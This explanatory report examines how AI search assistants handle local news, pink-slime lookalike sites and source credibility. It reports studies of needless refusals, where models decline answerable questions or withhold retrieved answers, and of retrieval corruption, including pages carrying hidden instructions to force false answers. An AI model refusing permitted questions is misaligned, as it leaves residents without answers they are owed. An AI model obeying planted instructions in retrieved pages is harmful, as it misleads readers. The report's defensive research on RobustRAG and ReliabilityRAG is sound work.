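The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often. This comparison covers only two pairs of products, and Grok 3 was a different model from the free Grok 2. The test also measured whether tools could trace a quotation, not whether they could answer questions about the news. Even so, it shows that several widely used products usually named a wrong page when they could not find the right one.

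The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, used more ordinary questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they reviewed, most often with sourcing.

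The refusal rate was 3% in an earlier BBC test, but the drop since then does not show a general decline in caution. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first test, and the second test involved many more broadcasters. A low refusal rate is also reasonable for questions about Elon Musk's birthplace or the World Cup, because sources are plentiful. The more revealing failures were on unsettled subjects. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

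The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's call for new AI rules at a United Nations event in July, still gives the 2025 figures.

Refusals also seem to depend heavily on the subject. In early 2026, for example, Google switched to bare lists of links for many election questions. In the Tow Center's earlier test, Gemini declined to identify excerpts that appeared political, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. An assistant that avoids a whole subject has not necessarily detected a lack of evidence. It may refuse a question about a school board election that the county clerk's website answers, yet guess when asked about a landfill vote for which it has no source.

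### The cost of declining too often

In NewsGuard's yearly audits, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to figures that BBC/EBU quotes. Over the same period, the share of responses repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If all the other answers were debunks, their share rose from 51% to 65%, and users got 14 additional correct answers for every 17 additional false ones.

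Some models decline far too often. In the single-document part of the test by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. The researchers had given the answerable questions minor flaws to provoke needless refusals, so this rate would probably be lower in normal use. Claude 4 Sonnet struck a better balance. It refused for the right reason in 73.0% of cases where refusal was correct, although this fell to 36.1% with several documents.

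Needless refusals also occur with newer models and unaltered documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares systems built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reports that in a third of one commercial product's failures during pilot runs, the product had retrieved the answer but refused to give it. A search assistant could fail this way if a county's minutes recorded the landfill vote under the name of a waste permit.

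Models can become more cautious with a modest loss of accuracy. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, telling six models that they could decline to answer raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. However, half the test questions were unanswerable. If only a tenth of residents' questions were, the instruction would add about one correct abstention per 100 questions but lose 1.4 correct answers.

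The confidence an assistant needs before answering depends partly on what else the resident can consult. Suppose, with invented values, that a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and declining scores half a point because the resident can check the local newspaper instead. An assistant that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 75%. If the newspaper closes, declining scores nothing and the threshold drops to 50%.

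This is a reason for assistants to answer more readily in news deserts, but the newspaper might also have corrected wrong answers. If errors now last longer and each carries a three-point penalty, the threshold returns to 75%. The subject also matters, because a wrong answer about the dump's opening hours wastes a trip, while one about a ballot deadline can keep someone from voting.

### What a partial answer should contain

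An assistant can often avoid the choice between guessing and declining by answering only part of the question. If it had found the agenda and one unsigned report, it might answer the landfill question like this:

> The county's agenda for Tuesday lists a vote on expanding the landfill. I found no minutes or other official record of the result. One website reports that the board approved the expansion, but it names no reporter and I could not confirm the claim. The county clerk's office should be able to tell you how the board voted.

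This answer gives the established fact and its source, then identifies what is missing. Keeping the unconfirmed claim separate lets a resident be confident about the agenda but doubtful about the approval. Naming the clerk's office gives the resident a next step, which matters most where there is no newspaper to check. If the vote was recent, the answer should also include the search date, since the county may post the minutes the next day.

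An assistant's statement that it found no official record is useful only if it looked for one. Agents often fail to check the underlying records when a plausible page offers a direct answer, according to *DRNOISE* (2026). In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a Google system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. It might find a county's meeting minutes that a single search would miss, but only if the county has posted them.

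Many tests would give this partial answer no more credit than "I don't know". Xie and colleagues, for example, count both as abstentions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) instead evaluates each part of a question separately, because abstaining can be right for one part and wrong for another. A resident might ask when the board met, how it voted and what the neighbours said about their wells. If the assistant found only the agenda, it should give the date and decline to answer the other two parts. A part-by-part score would be lower if it guessed the vote or withheld the date.

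## Experiments on judging a source: models and their users

To write a careful answer about the landfill when one of its sources is an unsigned report, an assistant has to recognise that the source is doubtful, give it less weight even when nobody has asked about it, and tell the reader about the problem. An assistant that can do one of these things can't necessarily do the others. For example, it might correctly name One Nation when asked who runs The Alaska Navigator, yet repeat a Navigator story in an answer about the Senate race without mentioning the owner.

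### Recognising a doubtful source when asked

*Pink Slime*, by Grotenstein and Forman, summarises a 2024–25 student project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which ChatGPT assessed more than 1,900 websites. ChatGPT generally judged pink-slime sites less trustworthy than real local outlets, but it still gave the pink-slime sites an average trustworthiness score of 7 out of 10.

The students' summary gives no average for the real outlets, no error rates and no model version, so the size of the gap is unknown. Even a clear gap could leave many errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that real outlets average 8 and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A cut-off of 7.5 would then pass 31% of the lookalikes and reject 31% of the real outlets. If it were applied to the 1,265 lookalikes that NewsGuard counted in 2024 and the 8,000 or so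 outlets in Medill's database, it would flag about 870 lookalikes and 2,470 real outlets, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged sites would be real. A cut-off of 5 would pass almost all the real outlets but catch only about 2% of the lookalikes.

A larger study, Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), tested how well models rate the credibility of news sites in general. It has since been updated to cover nine models from 2024. Each model received only a site's domain name and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site. Yang and Menczer compared the ratings for 7,523 sites with a combined score from several groups of human experts.

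Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, received a rating from all nine models. On those, the models' rankings agreed closely with one another (an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order) but only moderately with the experts' (0.50). Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, much of which the models probably share. If so, asking a second model about a site adds little independent evidence.

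Within each company's range, larger models were more likely to decline to rate a site, especially an unpopular one. Smaller models rated more sites but made more obvious errors, such as confusing one organisation with another. Five of the nine models took aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Models seem especially likely to make this mistake with local newspapers, because many share names such as "Times" and "Herald" and lookalike sites copy them.

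When models did give a rating, it was about as accurate for unpopular sites as for popular ones, but the test left out the hardest cases. It included only sites that human experts had rated and that were among the 5.5 million most popular in September 2022. A site as new as the Navigator would have met neither condition.

Models can lack information about even well-known outlets. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam asked nine models about the country's 20 most popular outlets, and the larger models often declined to answer for lack of information. A weekly in a rural American county has far fewer readers, and probably far less has been written about it.

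Declining to rate an unknown site is honest, but it doesn't help an assistant tell a real local weekly from a lookalike. An assistant that distrusts every unknown site will discard the weekly, which may have had the only reporter at the meeting, while one that trusts them all will accept the lookalike. To distinguish them, it has to look for evidence about the sites, such as named staff or another outlet's investigation of the owner. Yang and Menczer did not give the models the contents of the page, and they acknowledge that models might do better with them.

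Seven of the nine models also favoured left-leaning sites over right-leaning ones, compared with the experts. This might partly explain why assistants in NewsGuard's midterm audit cited left-leaning lookalikes three times as often as right-leaning ones. NewsGuard's explanation, that the left-leaning sites publish more, is at least as plausible, since a model can hardly apply a reputation to a site it has no information about.

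### What sways an answer

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an influential early experiment, which found that models gave little weight to signs of reliability. The researchers collected web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

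Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Adding a line at the top stating which question the text addressed raised a passage's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references, which people tend to find reassuring, had little effect or lowered it. A lookalike article headed "What did the county board decide about the landfill?" might therefore have beaten the official minutes, which have a heading like "Regular Session". However, the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the researchers did not show them the passages' web addresses or dates, so the experiment tested whether models respond to signs of reliability in the text, not whether they use prior information about a publisher.

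Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with the passages' win rates. A model's rating of a source may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will use it.

More recent experiments do name the publisher. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. When the models ranked the outlets directly, their rankings matched these choices well in some cases and poorly in others. Telling the models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

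These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the outlets included major names such as the BBC and CNN. Schuster's experiment is closer to the case of a little-known local paper, because none of its newspapers existed. He and his co-authors put fictional places into common American newspaper names, such as "The [place] Herald". The models therefore had only the names to judge by when they favoured newspapers over private individuals.

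Schuster also found that most models slightly preferred a newspaper named after the place in question to one from elsewhere. Owners of pink-slime sites choose names of this kind, such as North Boston News, so the models' preference for newspapers could help any site with a suitable name. Models would still favour a real weekly over a rumour on social media, but this preference wouldn't help them distinguish the weekly from an imitation.

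A site that takes over a real paper's name may gain more. Khan and colleagues found that models usually give similar preference to different versions of an outlet's name, such as its brand and its web address, if the spellings are close, and they warn that impersonators could exploit this. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text treat eight news brands, also warns that someone could use a model's associations with an outlet to launder content. The strangers who revived the Ashland Daily Tidings had both its old name and its old web address.

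Models can choose a worse item when it comes from a preferred source. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for products, hotels and research papers that met a list of requirements. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, the models still chose it about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavoured source. Hiding where the items came from weakened the preference.

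If the same happens with news, an assistant might choose a national outlet's brief mention of a landfill dispute over a county weekly's full account. Song and colleagues found that missing information can make a model rely on preconceptions about a source, and that supplying the information reduces the preference. Local pages often lack details, so a model might rely more on reputation when judging them. But news differs from shopping, where a model can check each item against a list of requirements, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on local reporting.

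### Repetition and reputation

In Schuster's experiment, repetition reversed the models' preference for credible sources, and three versions of the test help explain why. Each version used tables in which a government agency made one claim and social media users made a different one. The researchers measured how far the models' answers moved towards the social media users' claim, in percentage points of probability.

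| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6 points |

The models responded mostly to repeated text. Their answers shifted almost as much when one user's table appeared twice as when two users agreed, and shifted little when two users shared one table. A sensible reader would do nearly the opposite, giving some extra weight to a second independent source and none to a repeated claim from the same source.

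This is worse than the error in the earlier calculation, where an assistant mistook three sites with one owner for independent sources. An assistant that responds to repeated text could give extra weight even to a story that appears twice under the same name. Repetition also helps accurate reports, as when several outlets carry the same wire story. But in a county with one newspaper and a network of lookalikes, the network can produce more copies than the newspaper.

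Schuster's models had at most 72 billion parameters, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Current assistants may do better when they have time to compare sources. But larger models have the weakness too. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 gave up answers they had learned in training more readily when a passage stated the contrary evidence two or three times. Older models such as Llama 2 did not show this effect.

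The models also seldom abstained when they should have. In a version of Schuster's test that offered "Can't be answered" as an option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability of less than 3%, although the two conflicting tables were equally plausible. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly found that a model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was. An assistant could therefore recognise that a site is doubtful and still sound sure of a claim it found there.

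### Telling the reader

None of these experiments measures whether a model tells users what kind of source its answer relies on. In most of them, the model can only pick an option or give a rating, so it can't warn that the only source is a campaign site. The best evidence on disclosure comes from NewsGuard's midterm audit, in which one answer in 168 mentioned that a source was partisan.

Audits can't show why the model didn't say who owned the site. It may have had no information about the owner, or it may have had the information and left it out. The passage it received may also have lacked the owner's name, since the Navigator put that in faint type at the bottom of the page.

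An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give an assistant a Navigator article about the Senate race and include the ownership notice in half the trials. In a separate conversation, they could ask the assistant who runs the site. If the assistant mentions One Nation only when the notice is included, passing more of each page to the model would help. If it can name One Nation when asked but omits the name from its answers even when the notice is included, the problem is how the model writes its answers.

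### What users reward

Developers would have a commercial reason to fix this if users preferred answers with better sources, but there is little sign that they do. Yang's study found no significant preference for better news outlets in user votes from the AI Search Arena, a website where people compare answers from two search models. Length influenced those votes most, and longer answers tended to win.

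The votes don't show that people are indifferent to bad sources. Depending on the company, about 90% or more of news citations went to high-quality outlets, so the comparisons can rarely have set a good source against a bad one. Users might object to a pink-slime site if they knew what it was. But training models on votes like these would make their answers longer and do little to improve how they choose or describe sources.

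Citations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

The effect was stronger among people with less education, which matters because adults in news deserts are much less likely than other Americans to have a degree. But the questions were about national policy, and people may know enough about their own town to notice a mistake.

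Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part of an answer. The highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the information, whether it showed high or low confidence. An assistant that is open about its uncertainty may therefore lose some trust even in its well-supported claims. That would give a company that wants its product to seem trustworthy another reason to leave such signals out.

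### Whether readers can recognise a lookalike

Readers who see the whole site don't reliably object to it either. Harvey reports in *Pink slime alert* that 46% of participants in a study by Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, preferred an algorithmically produced local site to a traditional one. Among those who first received a tip sheet about checking bylines and looking up the publisher, 41% still did. People used the tip sheet's advice, but it changed few preferences. Some may have recognised the automated site and liked it anyway. Harvey suggests that such sites can be more pleasant to read because they generally carry no intrusive advertisements.

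The Tow Center assigned readers to partisan local sites and asked for their impressions during a study. Most thought the sites were of poor quality, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and a majority rated them untrustworthy. Yet a very narrow majority considered the coverage fair and balanced. Only about a dozen participants noticed a conservative bias at the start, but roughly a third did by the end, and fewer suspected that a partisan organisation was responsible.

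Digital Content Next (2022), a trade association of online publishers, reports that only a minority of participants investigated who was behind their assigned site, and that participants called the lack of transparency "shocking" and "unsettling". Readers evidently care about ownership once they notice it. This is a good argument for having the assistant mention it, since someone who gets one paragraph from a chatbot has much less chance to become suspicious than someone who follows a site for days.

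People seem to use the same shortcut as the models. PoliSciData's *Local Media's Trust Boost Masks Quality Amid Changing News Landscape* describes survey experiments that varied whether an unfamiliar outlet had a local reference in its name. In these experiments, people treated a local focus as a sign of credibility. A name like North Boston News may therefore influence both the model that selects the page and the reader who glances at the citation.

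### Searching to check a story

Searching online to check a news story can backfire where sources are poor. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading story, a relative increase of 19%.

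In the second experiment, people judged a story before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false story as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false story changed their answer the other way. The effect was about as large when different people judged the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had a chance to respond.

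In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false stories among people who got unreliable news sites for at least a tenth of their results. It had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable news sites. The pattern is what the theory of data voids would predict, though people chose their own search terms, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

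In the first experiment, searching also made people 7.2 points more likely to believe true stories, with a larger gain for true stories from low-quality sources than for those from mainstream ones. That would help a resident who doubts an accurate school board recap on a pink-slime site. But searching does little to help people tell true stories from false ones when it raises belief in both by similar amounts.

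The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap came from searches finding the original article again, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable source 63% of the time, while searches containing "famine" without "engineered" never did.

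These experiments used ordinary search results, before chatbots with web search were widely available. An assistant that rewrites questions could replace a loaded phrase with the neutral term before searching, which would protect people who paste in a headline. It could also keep the phrase because it looks like the name of something specific, which is what a campaign that invented the phrase "Oak Street bailout" would want.

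## Tests of remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to protect an assistant's answers from bad sources, mostly in settings where good sources were plentiful. To see how each might work in a news desert, suppose a search about the landfill returns four pages. One is the board's minutes, which record that it postponed the expansion. The other three are from lookalike sites with the same hidden owner, and they report that the board approved it.

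### Giving reliable sources more weight

A search system can favour good sources by adjusting their scores. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability value for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. But the collection's labels showed which sources were weak. A site made to look like a local newspaper would probably be labelled "local newspaper" and get a newspaper's reliability value.

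Another approach is to pass every document to the model with a note about its credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, using news questions for which three-quarters of the articles were fake, the same share as in the landfill example. The notes alone raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23% to 41% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43% to 28%. The researchers then trained smaller models on about 15,000 examples that showed how to use such notes. One of them, Mistral 7B, got 20% of the questions right with no notes, 32% with notes, and 61% with notes after training.

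These notes were always correct, because the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves and marked them as unreliable. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses accurate ratings, but doesn't show where an assistant would get them for a county's websites. Pan and colleagues also found that discarding documents with low ratings worked less well than keeping them with a note, since imprecise ratings lead the system to discard some useful documents. In a county where the only honest local site is too new to have a reputation, an assistant that discards low-rated documents could lose that site.

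Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to estimate the reliability of sources without human ratings. Their system puts a set of test questions to each source separately and treats the most common answer to each question as correct. It scores each source by how often it gave the most common answer, then repeats the voting and scoring, giving more weight to high-scoring sources, until the scores settle.

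The estimates were fairly accurate for well-known sources. The system estimated that 17.5% of one politician's fact-checked claims were true, compared with an actual figure of 16.5%. For an account that posts breaking news on X, it estimated 66%, compared with an actual 74%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the larger error to a shortage of other sources on recent events, and they warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics for the same reason. County government is probably one such topic.

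The method can also fail when several sources have the same owner. Suppose an honest weekly and the three lookalikes answer 100 test questions. They agree on 90, such as basketball scores and meeting dates. On the other ten, the weekly is right and the lookalikes share the same false answer. The lookalikes win those ten votes by three to one, so the system gives them a reliability of 100% and the weekly 90%. Repeating the vote does not change the result. In simulations with nine sources, the method performed much better than simple voting when most of the sources were unreliable. That can happen if unreliable sources make different mistakes, but sites that publish the same copy repeat the same mistakes.

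### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all its pages together, one bad page can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each page (or small group of pages) separately and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. For short written answers, it extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them alone.

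The method comes with a mathematical guarantee for some questions. In the voting version, bad pages can't change the result if the answer with the most votes from honest pages leads the next one by more votes than there are bad pages. Suppose ten pages match a question and one is bad. If six of the nine honest pages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and two support none, the right answer leads by five votes, so the bad page can't change the result, whatever it contains.

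The guarantee fails in the landfill example because the one honest page gives the true claim a lead of only one vote, and there are three bad pages. The false claim wins three to one. Voting may even do harm here, because it would hide the conflict between the pages. A model that read all four together could detect that the official minutes contradict the other three and alert the resident.

The keyword version has a different weakness when there are few pages. In the main tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in three answers or a fifth of them, whichever was fewer. With four answers, one appearance is enough, so the filter removes nothing. The model would have to write its final answer from a list containing both "approved" and "postponed".

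When one of ten pages was bad, attacks that had succeeded up to 100% of the time against an undefended system succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. On one set of news questions, a small model got 71% right when there was no attack, and the guarantee covered 38%. The method took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The guarantee covered fewer questions as the number of bad pages rose, and none when five of the ten were bad. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, and point out that even a person could not answer accurately from the pages alone if bad ones outnumbered useful ones. A person could, however, check other sources, for example by calling the county clerk.

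Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) added information about search rank in *ReliabilityRAG*. Their system also answers from each page separately, but then checks which answers contradict one another and keeps the largest set of pages whose answers are consistent. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, when the top page contained hidden instructions to give a false answer. A second model scored the biographies out of 100.

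| System | News questions right, no attack | News questions right, attack | Biography score, no attack | Biography score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81 | 66 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 60 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 78 |

ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as usual when there was no attack, and it was much better than RobustRAG at long answers. But its main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are bad. Among the four landfill pages, the three lookalikes form the largest consistent set, so the system would throw out the minutes even if they ranked first.

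In the experiments, each page counted separately. If a system recognised that the three lookalikes had the same owner and kept only one, the two remaining pages would tie, and the system would choose the higher-ranked one. Its answer would then be correct if the search engine ranked official records first.

### Curated collections

Another possible remedy is to limit an assistant's searches to material that people have already checked. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reasoning and ordinary web search. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek about 6,100 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, and asked the models to predict the ratings. The main measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six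 ratings equally.

Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did not consistently beat comparable standard ones. Those that did better gained an average of 0.06, and one Google reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, scores rose by an average of 233%, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90.

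The paper describes the gains from web search as moderate, but they varied widely by model. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while Google's models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. The curated summaries added another 0.16 even for GPT-4o with search. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may search better.

The database held a summary for every claim in the test, and each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. For 96% of claims, the right summary was among the first three results, so the models mostly had to find a published rating and copy it. The study shows that models can use good evidence when someone has prepared it, but in a news desert, probably nobody has checked a claim about the county landfill.

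A more realistic collection for a county would be a list of trusted websites. OpenAI allows up to 100 sites in a restricted search, which is enough to cover the county clerk, the school districts, the courts, the relevant state agencies and any honest newsroom nearby. In the landfill example, such a search would return the minutes and none of the lookalikes. If the clerk had not yet posted the minutes, it would return nothing, which might at least lead the assistant to say that it found no record. The main drawback is the work of choosing sites for each of the country's 3,144 counties and keeping the lists up to date.

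NewsGuard's chatbot is a commercial version of this idea. According to NewsGuard, it draws on 12,000 sources that the company rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has assessed. These include local news startups, newsletters by single authors, and state and local government websites. NewsGuard says the chatbot excludes sites that pose as local news. In its launch announcement, the company promises users news from "last night's town board" but gives no accuracy figures. NewsGuard operates in nine countries, and Medill counts about 8,000 outlets in the United States alone, so the collection may well lack many small American ones. If no reporter attended a town board meeting, the chatbot has only the town's website to draw on.

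### Ratings, blocklists and labels

Ratings can also reach readers directly. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its paid browser extension would show a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. In the company's example, the extension gives the Russian state news agency TASS, cited by ChatGPT, a score of 15 out of 100 and warns readers to "proceed with maximum caution". The announcement has no data on whether people who see the scores make better judgements. The extension also reaches only those who pay for it, who are probably already warier than most readers.

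Labels of this kind can help when an assistant doesn't say who owns a site, provided that someone has rated the site. The extension offers detailed labels for more than 13,000 sites, but a lookalike can mislead readers before anyone investigates it. The Alaska Independent had existed for ten weeks when the Juneau Independent revealed its publisher. A blocklist that relied on press reports would have missed it until then, and in a county without a newspaper the delay could be much longer.

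Blocklists have practical limits too. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can block up to 100 domains, while NewsGuard counted 1,265 pink-slime sites in 2024. Blocking the largest networks first would help, but their owners can cheaply register new addresses.

People also object to giving a private company so much influence over what counts as reliable. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and corrects errors. In 2019, for example, it reversed its rating of the British site MailOnline as unreliable. But a newsroom with two employees may not notice a bad rating or have time to contest it.

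Most new lookalike sites have no rating, but a site just started by a retired reporter has none either, and it may be the only honest news site in the county. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to use unrated sites but tell the reader that their owner and record are unknown, especially when no other source supports the claim.

The companies that make assistants say little publicly about how they handle this. OpenAI and Google offer only the general statements about ranking and spam described earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer documentation explains how to allow or block particular domains when their models search the web. Those controls help someone building a product for one county, but a resident who uses the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude app depends on the company's choices. None of these statements includes measured results for local news or explains when an assistant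 should mention that a source is partisan.

### Warnings about data voids

Google shows a warning banner when its systems have little confidence in the overall quality of a search's results, and another when nothing matches the search well. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, first in October 2023 and again in March and September 2024.

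About 1% of the searches produced a banner, and at least 98% of those banners were about poor matches. The low-quality warning appeared for only 0.021% of searches in the first round and 0.015% in the second. The researchers repeated the affected searches every few hours, and on average 3.2% of those with the warning had lost it by the next check. Searches restricted to a single website never received the warning, even if the website was notoriously unreliable.

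By the third round, the low-quality warning had disappeared. The average quality of the results had barely changed, so Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google dropped the feature. They trained a model to recognise results pages like those that had carried the warning, and it identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had. The true number is uncertain because the model learned from Google's inconsistent decisions, but a simpler measure based on the average quality of the websites gave a similar total.

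The shared searches included many posted to steer others towards a conspiracy theory, so these rates don't apply to questions about landfills. The more common banner, for poor matches, seems better suited to an ordinary local void, where usually nobody has written about the subject. An assistant could give an equivalent warning in a sentence, such as "I found pages about the landfill but none about last night's vote".

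General warnings may reduce people's trust in accurate search results. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which 3,196 people judged search results about Covid-19, and found that warning banners might do this. Robertson and colleagues describe it as a possible small effect of warnings that sources have unknown reputations. In a county where every local site is obscure, such a warning would count against the honest one too. A specific warning that names the doubtful page and gives the reason should do less harm to accurate pages.

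### Disclosing who owns a site

An assistant can name a site's owner when it has that information, as in "The Alaska Navigator, run by a group allied with Senate Republicans, reports that...". This adds a few words and lets the assistant keep using a partisan site that has accurate information. ChatGPT's note about Chinese state media shows that assistants can do this, but in NewsGuard's midterm audit they almost never did. This failure is well documented, but there is much less evidence about what happens when a company tries to fix it.

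Laws require only some of this information to be published. American election rules require registered political committees to identify themselves on their websites, but do not cover every nonprofit or company that might run a lookalike. The European Union's Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, goes further and requires news providers to make their owners' names easily accessible. Even that may not help if the assistant never reads the part of the site that gives the name, as could happen with the Navigator's footer.

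Publishers could state their ownership in a standard form in each page's code, where a search system could read it along with the article. Dishonest publishers would leave it out or lie, so the assistant would still need independent records. But the information could inform readers, and it would let a system group sites with a common owner, which could correct the three-to-one vote in the landfill example.

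### Paying for local reporting

All these methods depend on someone having published accurate information. Payments from AI companies could encourage publishers to produce more of it, or at least to stop blocking crawlers. An analysis of more than 14,000 search results, described in an article from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found that Google's AI summaries often leave out better sources that restrict the company's training crawler. Paying those publishers for a licence could bring their reporting back into the answers.

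Revenue sharing may bring in too little to support a newsroom. NewsGuard charges $6 a month for its chatbot and promises half of the revenue to the publishers it cites. If 500 people in a county of 26,000 subscribed, and half the citations they saw went to the local weekly, the weekly would receive $750 a month, assuming NewsGuard divides the money by citations. That would help with the printing bill but would not cover a reporter's salary. A county with no outlet would have no local publisher to receive the money.

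Waldman argues for much larger investments. He estimates that restoring enough community news would take a few billion dollars a year. He proposes that OpenAI's nonprofit put a tenth of its roughly $100 billion stake in the company into an endowment for local journalism, which he calculates would produce $450 million a year. Serving only the 238 counties that are news deserts would cost far less. If a reporter costs $75,000 a year, two in each county would cost about $36 million a year. A national programme would also have to help the many counties whose last outlet is close to failing.

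Waldman would prefer to pay newsrooms for each local reporter they hire or keep, which would give ghost newspapers a reason to do more reporting. He compares this to an Illinois tax credit for employing local reporters. Illinois lost more newspapers than any other state in Medill's 2026 count, but it might have lost even more without the credit. A better test would compare newsrooms that received the money with similar ones that did not, and count their reporters and stories as well as their closures.

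### Newsroom chatbots and meeting records

Newsrooms can also build their own assistants. The University of North Carolina's Center for Innovation and Sustainability in Local Media developed four with news organisations in North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia, and describes them in *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots*. Each chatbot used only material its newsroom supplied. Atlanta Civic Circle's answered questions about the 2025 local elections, while the News Reporter's, in the small town of Whiteville, mostly dealt with subscriptions, advertisements and obituaries.

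This project has limited outcome data. The four chatbots received 185 queries in 45 days, about one a day each. About a third of the conversations ended with "I don't know", often because the chatbot's material was out of date. That answer may be better than guessing, but the centre found that each one damaged users' trust. Chatbots with a narrow purpose did best, and one newsroom got fewer repetitive calls from customers. Each chatbot took less than a month to build and needed no technical staff in the newsroom. Upkeep was the hardest part, because chatbots without an automatic link to the newsroom's publishing system soon became outdated. The centre published no accuracy scores, and all four places already had a newsroom, so the project shows little about what a chatbot could do in a news desert.

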